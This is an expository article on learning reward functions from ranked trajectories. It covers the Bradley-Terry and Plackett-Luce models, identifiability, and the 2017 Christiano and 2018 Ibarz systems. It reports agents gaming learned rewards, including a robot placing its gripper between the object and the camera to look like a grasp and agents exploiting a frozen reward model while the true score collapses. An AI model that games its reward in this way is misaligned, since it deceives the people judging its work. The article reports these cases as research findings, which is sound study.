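# Learning reward functions from ranked trajectories in reinforcement learning

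## How a reward function is inferred from ranked behaviour

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number (the reward) after each step it takes in an environment, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Somebody has to write the function that produces those numbers, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

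*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four difficulties in designing a reward function by hand. First, an agent may exploit the reward. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, a reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, and balancing the two is hard. Third, some events, such as a patient's death in a model of cancer treatment, ought to carry an infinitely negative reward. Standard algorithms cannot handle this, so the designer has to pick a finite number. Fourth, when a task has several objectives, the designer has to specify a trade-off between them, which may be unknown. A person who cannot resolve any of these difficulties may still be able to watch two attempts and tell which went better.

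### The decision problem with its reward removed

Such a task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. Wirth and colleagues replace the reward function with the probability $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ that an expert prefers one course of behaviour, $\tau_1$, to another, $\tau_2$. The learner has only a finite sample of judgements, not $\rho$ itself, and some of those judgements may be mistaken or contradict the rest.

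A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions that an agent produces, and a *segment* $\sigma$ is a short stretch cut from one. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its *policy*. The *return* of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards,

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t),$$

with a factor $\gamma^t$ in front of each reward where a paper discounts. Christiano and colleagues leave the discount out, which amounts to supposing that the judge does not mind when, within a segment, something happens. The *reward model* $\hat r$ is the function, usually a neural network, that a method fits to the judgements and then uses in place of the missing reward; $\hat R$ is the return that it implies. Most experiments also involve a *ground-truth reward*, the one built into the benchmark, which the experimenters hide from the learner.

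An expert could also compare single actions or single states. But to choose between two actions, the expert has to foresee their long-run consequences, whereas a trajectory shows the outcome. That is why Wirth and colleagues call trajectory comparisons the least demanding kind for the expert. They are harder for the algorithm to learn from, because a judgement on fifty steps doesn't show which of them led to it. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem.

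### The probability of a single comparison

Fitting a reward to judgements requires some assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Applied to segments, it reads

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\hat R(\sigma^2)-\hat R(\sigma^1)\big)}.$$

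The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives more than 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

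To fit the reward model, one looks for the function $\hat r$ under which the recorded judgements are as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big[y_1\log p+y_2\log(1-p)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs, $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first segment of the pair wins, and $(y_1, y_2)$ is the label. A judge who prefers the first segment produces the label (1, 0), and one who prefers the second produces (0, 1). A tie becomes (0.5, 0.5). If the judge cannot compare the two segments at all, the pair drops out of the data. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses the same labels and the same loss on video games.

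Suppose the current reward model gives two segments returns of 2 and 1. The loss for that pair is $-\log 0.731 = 0.31$ if the judge prefers the first segment and $-\log 0.269 = 1.31$ if the judge prefers the second. For a tie, the loss is the average of these, 0.81. The tie loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the two returns are equal, so training on a tie pulls the returns together.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is the predicted probability minus the label, so a surprising judgement changes the model more than an expected one. In the example, the derivative has a magnitude of 0.73 for the surprising judgement and 0.27 for the expected one. Because the return is a plain sum of rewards, the derivative is the same for the reward at every step in a segment. A single comparison therefore cannot identify which step mattered, but many comparisons can if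 good and bad steps appear in different combinations.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents this probability and this loss as the standard framework. Critics have questioned the assumption that a judge's preference depends only on the rewards inside the segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two cars. One is still speeding towards a brick wall when the segment ends, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher return because only the scrape is penalised, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose replacing the return with *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. In their grid-world study, regret predicted people's choices better. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*,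 object that a judge may not know what the best policy would do. They assume instead that the judge adds to the return a rough estimate of how the current policy will perform after the segment ends.

### From pairs to full rankings

A judge with several segments at hand can put them all in order. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all $K$ segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, write $\sigma^{(1)}$ for the segment ranked first and $\sigma^{(K)}$ for the one ranked last, and the probability of the whole order is then

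$$\hat P[\sigma^{(1)}\succ\cdots\succ\sigma^{(K)}]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp \hat R(\sigma^{(j)})}.$$

The last factor is always 1, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry when $K=2$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all recorded rankings.

If three segments, A, B and C, have returns 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those returns are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probability that A ranks first is 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. With A removed, the probability that B ranks above C is 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The correct ranking therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the reverse ranking has probability 0.024.

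The Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models agree on how likely A is to rank above B. Under Plackett-Luce, three of the six possible orders place A above B, with probabilities 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066. These add up to 0.731, the same probability that Bradley-Terry gives for A and B alone. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that the pairs within any Plackett-Luce ranking follow Bradley-Terry.

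That property makes *rank-breaking* plausible, a shortcut that splits a ranking into all the pairs it implies and fits them with the ordinary pairwise loss. A ranking of $K$ segments yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so three segments give three pairs and five give ten. In the example, the pairs are A over B (0.731), A over C (0.881) and B over C (0.731), with a total loss of 0.75, against 0.72 for the full ranking. The losses differ because rank-breaking treats the pairs as if they came from separate judgements. Three separate judgements could form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a single ranking cannot do. At these returns, they would form one about 13% of the time. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, for rewards linear in known features, both fits converge on the true reward,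 and that the full-ranking fit does so more efficiently once data are plentiful.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited data would not determine the reward completely. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the return of a segment with $L$ steps by $cL$. When segments have equal length, this changes neither the differences between their returns nor the probabilities that Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce assigns, so $c$ cannot be inferred from the judgements.

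Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. If every trajectory from a given state has the same length, the constant shifts all returns equally and the best policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues use a grid world in which the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Suppose the goal is three steps away and the episode stops after ten steps at the latest. Going straight to the goal returns −3 and wandering returns −10, so the best policy heads for the goal. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the direct route returns +3 and wandering returns +10, so the best policy stays away from the goal for as long as it can. Yet two segments of two steps each, which used to tie at −2, now tie at +2, so a reward model can fit the judgements perfectly and still train the agent to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues report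 that this problem arose "dramatically" in their own experiments.

The most common remedy is to give all episodes the same length. Christiano and colleagues did so for a related reason: ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the learner information about the task that no judge supplied. The documentation of imitation, a software library of reward-learning and imitation-learning algorithms, illustrates this with two standard tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls; in MountainCar it drives up a hill and the episode ends at the top. A learner can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right. An algorithm biased towards positive rewards will therefore look good on CartPole whether or not it has learned anything from its data. By default, the library stops with an error if certain reward-learning algorithms are trained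 on episodes of varying length.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another solution. After an episode ends, the agent stays in a final state forever and receives a reward of exactly 0 there. This fixes the zero point, because a segment that runs past the end of an episode contains steps whose reward cannot shift with the others. Comparing it with a segment still in progress shows whether an ordinary step is worth more or less than 0. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues set the sign by hand. Episodes in their simulated aircraft-landing task generally end in success, so they force all rewards to be negative, which gives the agent a reason to finish. This works, but it brings back some of the designer's knowledge that the judgements were meant to replace.

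Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the order of the segments or the best policy, but it does change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. Returns of 2 and 1 become 20 and 10, and the probability of preferring the better segment rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. The scale of the reward therefore represents how consistent the judge is. Bewley and colleagues make this explicit with a temperature $\beta$ that divides the difference in returns. Since the probability depends only on the ratio of that difference to $\beta$, no set of comparisons can distinguish large rewards from a reliable judge. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* still reports that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale in practice, and sets the spread of the learned rewards by trial and error.

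Rankings from a judge who never errs also fail to show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that yields either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal odds. If the win is worth 11, the risky action averages +0.5 and the agent should take it; if the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, an unerring judge who compares outcomes by their returns ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the labels are identical even though the right action differs. Labels from a judge who errs at the Bradley-Terry rate do contain information about the size of the win in principle, because errors become rarer as the difference in return grows. But the chance of an error between the win and the safe result is about 1 in 60,000 for a win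 of 11 and 1 in 8,000 for a win of 9, so no realistic number of labels on that pair would distinguish the two cases.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) examines how precisely any source of data can identify a reward function. Each source sorts reward functions into groups whose members would produce exactly the same data, so even a learner with unlimited data may end up with any member of the right group. This ambiguity is harmless if all members lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether the differences that the data cannot reveal would change what the agent does than whether a learned reward is "the" correct one.

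### Fitting the reward, then training on it

The standard procedure has two steps. The first uses supervised learning to fit $\hat r$ to judgements of collected segments by minimising the loss. The second trains the agent with any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm, using $\hat r$ to supply the reward at every step. Between the steps, Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread, because the judgements do not determine the rewards' offset. This amounts to choosing a value for the constant $c$, which is safe because their episodes all have the same length. A reward model is useful because it can score millions of steps that no judge has looked at.

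Some methods train the policy directly on the judgements, without a reward model. Assmus and colleagues do this by using preferences between segments to estimate how much better one policy is than another.

In the *online* form, the two steps alternate. The agent acts, the judge compares some of its latest segments, the reward model is refitted to all the judgements so far, and the agent trains on the new version. This helps because the improving policy reaches states that its earlier versions never visited, where the reward model can only extrapolate, and new judgements correct the model there. However, the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, which complicates training.

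In the *offline* form, the behaviour data are fixed in advance and the agent cannot act in the environment to collect more. A method that learns from stored experience is not offline if its agent keeps adding to that experience. Katkuri and colleagues, for example, train with soft actor-critic (SAC), an "off-policy" algorithm that learns from old transitions as well as new ones, while their agent continues to collect trajectories. "Offline" and "off-policy" are easy to confuse, and Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call SAC an offline algorithm.

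In offline learning, Zhu and colleagues show that a good fit to the comparisons does not guarantee a good policy. For a dataset of any size, there are problems on which the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls, on average, at least 0.1 short of the best policy. This happens because the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the data may be too high by chance. A *pessimistic* method avoids the problem by lowering the estimated reward of those actions. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study datasets in which each label applies to whole trajectories of $H$ steps. For a pessimistic method, and under standard assumptions about the functions it can represent, they bound the shortfall from the best policy by a quantity of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $C$ measures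 how much more often the best policy visits any state and action than the data do. With pairwise preferences instead of numerical scores, the bound has the same form up to constants that depend on the preference model. If $C$ stays the same, the bound requires sixteen times as many trajectories to guarantee the same shortfall when trajectories are twice as long.

### Where the labels come from and how results are scored

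People were the original source of judgements, and they are the source that matters where no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long. Because human time is expensive and people's judgements differ, much of the research uses a *scripted teacher*, a program that picks the segment with the higher ground-truth return, in some versions with deliberate errors. Other models are a newer source of judgements. Katkuri and colleagues have GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts both images and text, rank pictures of a simulated robot arm by how far the task has progressed. The number of judgements a method may request is its *feedback budget*, and a comparison between methods means little unless their budgets are the same.

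Researchers usually score a learned reward function using the ground-truth reward. They train a policy on the learned reward, let it act, and add up the benchmark's ground-truth rewards for its behaviour. The natural comparison is with an agent trained on the ground-truth reward itself, and Christiano and colleagues aimed to come close to that agent's performance with far less information. Because training involves chance, researchers average the results of several runs with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix the randomness of a run.

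When a scripted teacher provides the labels, the same hidden function also scores the resulting behaviour, so the score measures fairly directly how much of that function the method recovered. When people provide the labels, the score measures this only if they wanted what the benchmark rewards. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with simulated robots whose built-in reward penalised large torques. They removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torques. For behaviour that no benchmark rewards, such as a backflip, they could evaluate the result only by having people watch it.

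### The work before 2017

Three lines of research from 2011 and 2012 supplied most of the parts of the method. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) had the agent try each available action in a sample of states and follow its current policy from there. Comparing the resulting trajectories showed which action was better in each state. For each pair of actions, a classifier then learned to predict the better one in any state, and the new policy took the action that the classifiers chose most often. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag (2011, 2012) asked for preferences between whole trajectories and fitted a score to them, a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Their loss fell to zero once the preferred trajectory's score was higher by a fixed margin. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) kept a probability distribution over policies, drew two policies from it, ran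 both for a few steps from the same starting state, and asked which run was better. A policy became more probable if it behaved more like the preferred runs. This required a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define when states have many dimensions.

A survey by Wirth and colleagues, including Akrour and Fürnkranz, uses this earlier work to illustrate three approaches: learning a policy directly (Wilson), learning a model of the preferences (Fürnkranz), and learning a numerical utility (Akrour), as reward models do. When two trajectories start in different states, a judge may prefer one merely because it started from a better position, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm at the time that could deal with this in practice. Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from Akrour's group and the comparison of short segments from Wilson's, but they could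 not reset their environments to a chosen state, so their segments generally began in different places. They acknowledged that this makes the judgements harder to interpret.

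## Learning from pairs of video clips, the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues

The preference methods of 2011 and 2012 dealt with small problems, such as the small discrete tasks and the continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom that Akrour's group studied. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied preference learning to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari video games, where the agent sees only the screen. They modeled the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds instead of whole trajectories. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but because the clips were short, this took less than ten times as much human time.

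### Three processes that run at once

The system works online, with three processes running at the same time. The policy acts and trains on the predicted rewards. A selection program cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person to compare. Supervised learning refits the reward model to these comparisons, and the updated reward parameters are sent back to the policy.

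The person presses the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They also received criteria for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. Because the contractors in the benchmark experiments applied written criteria close to what the benchmark rewards, these experiments tested whether comparisons could convey a goal that somebody had already put into words.

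The first comparisons, which make up a quarter of all labels on the robot tasks and number 500 on Atari, use clips from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then falls. On Atari it is roughly proportional to $5\cdot10^6/(T+5\cdot10^6)$ after $T$ frames, so it halves by five million frames and drops to a tenth by 45 million. This schedule gives the reward model a reasonable start and saves some labels for states that only a better policy reaches. On Atari the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels do not outweigh new ones.

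Later work kept the loop but dropped most of these details. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, starts from the loop, and PEBBLE, a system from the same year, kept it while learning from fewer labels. *UBP2* (2026), whose agent plans with a learned model of its environment, still uses an ensemble of networks to learn its rewards from preferences.

### Fitting a reward to fallible answers

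The 2017 reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each network trains on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the whole database. Each sample repeats some comparisons and omits about 37% of the database, so the networks differ, presumably most where labels are scarce. The system normalises each network's output separately and averages the results to get the reward.

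A network that trains on a few hundred labels can easily memorise them. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues hold out about 37% of the data for each network as a validation set. They also penalise large weights, adjusting the penalty during training to keep the loss on the validation set 10% to 50% above the loss on the training data.

They also changed the Bradley-Terry probability. Under the plain model, errors become vanishingly rare as the difference between two returns grows. But people press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the answer is. The system therefore assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, which gives

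$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05,$$

and the predicted probability never goes below 0.05 or above 0.95.

Suppose the reward model predicts a return 5 higher for the first segment than for the second, and the person picks the second. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the loss is 5.0 and its derivative with respect to the difference in returns has a magnitude of 0.99. When the model allows for random answers, the loss is 2.9 and the derivative's magnitude is 0.11, so one mistaken choice on an obvious pair barely changes the model. The drawback is that the derivative is just as small when the person is right and the model is confidently wrong.

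### Reward scale and policy algorithms

Comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward, so the designers had to choose one. They gave the learned reward a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. On Atari, they could have achieved the same effect by changing the learning rate and the entropy bonus (a small extra reward for acting randomly), but rescaling the reward let them keep the settings they used with the games' own rewards.

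Because the reward keeps changing during training, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise its expected return and had coped with changing rewards before. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. TRPO normally relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring, but when the reward changes, the agent may already have stopped trying actions that have become worthwhile. They therefore adjusted the entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and was the only TRPO setting they tuned. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which a second output estimates future returns and the policy learns from how much better or worse the results are than that estimate. They used standard settings and ran 16 copies of the game in parallel.

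### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues hid the ground-truth reward. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen, along with the speedometer in the racing game Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider.

The robot experiments covered eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all of them, although its runs were less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, from a scripted teacher that made no errors, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Differences in reward scale or in the entropy bonus could also explain such a small gap.

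Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels were clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn. The benchmark's own reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the method matched or came close to training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert it neared that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a great deal but never reached it. Runs with human feedback used 5,500 labels and often did about as well as runs with 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q\*bert the agent trained on human labels did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game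 are confusing. In Enduro the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. Agents score in that game by passing other cars, which they rarely do through random exploration, but people gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

Each experiment with human labels was a single run, while the curves for synthetic labels average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers did the labelling for two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The results therefore support the broad claim that people can replace the scripted teacher with a moderate increase in labels, but they provide little evidence about the size of the gap between human and synthetic labels on any one task.

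Labeling covered only a small part of training and cost little. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips amount to 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million in a training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost $36 (five hours at the US minimum wage) and the computing for a run about $25. They concluded that using even fewer labels would soon save little money.

### The backflip

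The method is meant for tasks that have no built-in reward. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. They also taught the two-legged Half-Cheetah to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and a car in the game Enduro to keep level with the traffic (about 1,300). The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves.

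OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the system, adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. It also describes a reward function that the team spent two hours writing by hand. That function multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and a few other quantities. It worked too, but the flip was "a lot less elegant". The advantage of comparisons was therefore the time saved and a flip that the system's builders thought looked better.

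The post also reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which evaluators rewarded because it looked like a grasp. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### Removing one component at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered, using 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. The most instructive failure came when they collected all the labels at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of strokes.

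Clip length also made a large difference on the robot tasks. Models trained on comparisons of single frames would have needed many more labels to do as well. A longer clip was more helpful than a shorter one, but less helpful per frame. People need some time to understand even a very short clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.

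Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to the exact total reward of each segment instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a number contains more information than a choice between two clips. They attribute this to the widely varying size of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they clipped rewards so that little more than the sign remained, neither kind of label was consistently better.

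### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The selection program evaluates ten pairs of segments for every pair that a person sees. Each of the three reward networks predicts which segment the person will prefer, and the program picks the pairs on which the predictions vary most, because the networks would learn little from an answer they all already predict.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes this disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of networks that give the first segment the higher probability. With three networks, the disagreement can only be 0, if they are unanimous, or 2/9, if they split two to one. Counting votes ignores each network's confidence. Networks that give the first segment probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 split two to one, and so do networks that give it 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. The human's answer will hardly change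 the first three networks, whose probabilities are all close to 0.5, but it will show that at least one of the second three is badly wrong.

Christiano and colleagues called their rule of choosing the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most a crude approximation, and in their own tests it made performance worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. They also tested a single network, but without an ensemble they had to choose pairs at random, so the test does not separate the effect of the ensemble from the effect of choosing by disagreement. In the 2018 follow-up, choosing by disagreement did not improve on random choice and slowed down updates of the reward model, so the designers dropped the ensemble.

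Later evidence on selecting pairs by disagreement is mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout, on the grounds that it reliably gave better policies than the other selection rules in B-Pref. *LEMUR* (2026) tests a related rule, which draws ten times as many pairs as needed and keeps those whose outcome is most uncertain. It reports only a modest gain over random choice, and a far larger effect from how much behaviour each query covered.

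Two other papers offer reasons why choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement might fail. According to *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the pairs with the most disagreement often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so labelling them improves the reward model in states the agent does not visit. *PB²* (2025) reports that the networks in an ensemble quickly become alike. If they share the same mistake, they can agree on a pair even when its label would be informative.

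Christiano and colleagues had suggested choosing queries by the expected value of the information in the answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested a rule of this kind, information gain, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Information gain is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. For the two sets of probabilities above, it is about 0.0003 bits and 0.65 bits, so the rule separates pairs that a count of votes treats as equal. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 control tasks with 60 comparisons each. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random choice with all five, measured by how well the reward models predicted new preferences. When they trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods performed similarly, so the benefit for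 the agent's behaviour is less certain.

### Adding demonstrations in 2018

A policy that explores at random may never produce a clip worth preferring, and people's comparisons supply only a few hundred bits of information an hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues, addresses both problems by adding recordings of an expert game tester, between three and nine episodes per game. The policy first learns to imitate the tester. People or a scripted teacher then compare clips of the policy, and the loop continues as before. In some runs, the program also paired each initial clip with a clip of the tester and labelled the tester's as better. The 500 initial pairs contained 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels without requiring anyone to compare them.

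Ibarz and colleagues also changed the policy algorithm to a version of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience. Stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, so the system recomputed them each time it drew a batch. Without demonstrations, the new agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, compared with 0 for the 2017 agent, but only 3,000 in Beamrider, compared with 10,000. The two systems differed in other ways too, but such large gaps suggest that scores depend heavily on the policy algorithm as well as on the learned reward.

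The experiments covered nine games and used between 1,133 and 6,800 labels, most of them synthetic. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where using preferences seriously hurt performance unless the demonstrations also supplied automatic labels. Preferences alone led to no progress in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, which both require long exploration.

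The following table gives average scores for the game tester, agents trained with 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic labels, and agents trained on the true reward with the same demonstrations.

| Game | Game tester | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
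| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games, although the learned reward was trained on labels for less than 1% of the agent's experience. Ibarz and colleagues count the agent's play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The agent also passed the tester's average in Breakout, but its scores varied greatly depending on whether it discovered how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. In Seaquest, it never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The scripted teacher's penalty for the end of a game was small, and an agent that stayed underwater had more time to shoot enemies.

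Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which matters little in most games but does harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also tried to guide the agent. Guidance of this kind had helped in Ant and Enduro a year earlier, but here it caused further trouble. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive.

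Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether they could train a new agent with a finished reward model. They froze the model from the best run in each game and trained an agent from scratch on its rewards. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one trained together with its reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly. When labelling continued during training, such episodes were temporary, since clips of the exploit soon reached the annotator and the next refit corrected the model. A new agent could reach states that the frozen model's labels did not cover, even though those labels came from an entire successful run. The Pong agents of 2017 had failed with a reward model trained only on early behaviour.

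## Rebuilding the 2017 system from its paper

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, but OpenAI released code only for the robots. It announced the code, called RL-Teacher, in the blog post *Gathering human feedback* (3 August 2017), about two months after the paper appeared. RL-Teacher included a reward model that works with any agent, several example agents, and a web application in which people compare clips. OpenAI said that everything except the agents came to fewer than 1,000 lines of Python.

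The *rl-teacher* documentation describes these parts as the paper's full system, but all its examples are robots in the MuJoCo simulator. For Atari, it points to a separate program by Max Harms, who also wrote much of *rl-teacher*. Harms's version stores the clips in a red-black tree, a data structure that keeps items in sorted order. Each new clip is compared with one near the middle, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on, so about ten comparisons can place a clip among 1,000.

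### Eight months of work

Matthew Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding the system for Atari as a side project. With synthetic preferences, one agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square, an easy test Rahtz invented, and another learned to play Pong. With human preferences, a third learned to keep level with the other cars in Enduro. The Pong and Enduro tasks came from the 2017 paper.

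The Enduro run took about two and a half hours. Rahtz spent an hour comparing 500 pairs of clips from a random policy and half an hour training the reward model on the answers. The agent then trained for an hour while Rahtz answered more queries. Each episode had a time limit to keep the weather in the game from changing, because a new background can confuse the reward model.

Rahtz had planned for three months, which was supposed to be a pessimistic estimate, and needed about eight. Other commitments caused much of the delay, but debugging also took far longer than writing code. Getting the system to work on a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as the first implementation. The computing cost about $850:

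| Where the runs took place | GPU time | CPU time | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 hours | 7,700 core-hours | $650 |
| FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning | 292 hours | – | $200 |
| University cluster | – | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 cores | – |

Training a Pong agent took about ten hours and cost about $5 on FloydHub, so most of the $850 presumably went to runs that failed or tested an idea. Rahtz attributes a large part of the total to the need to repeat every run with several seeds.

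### A normalisation error

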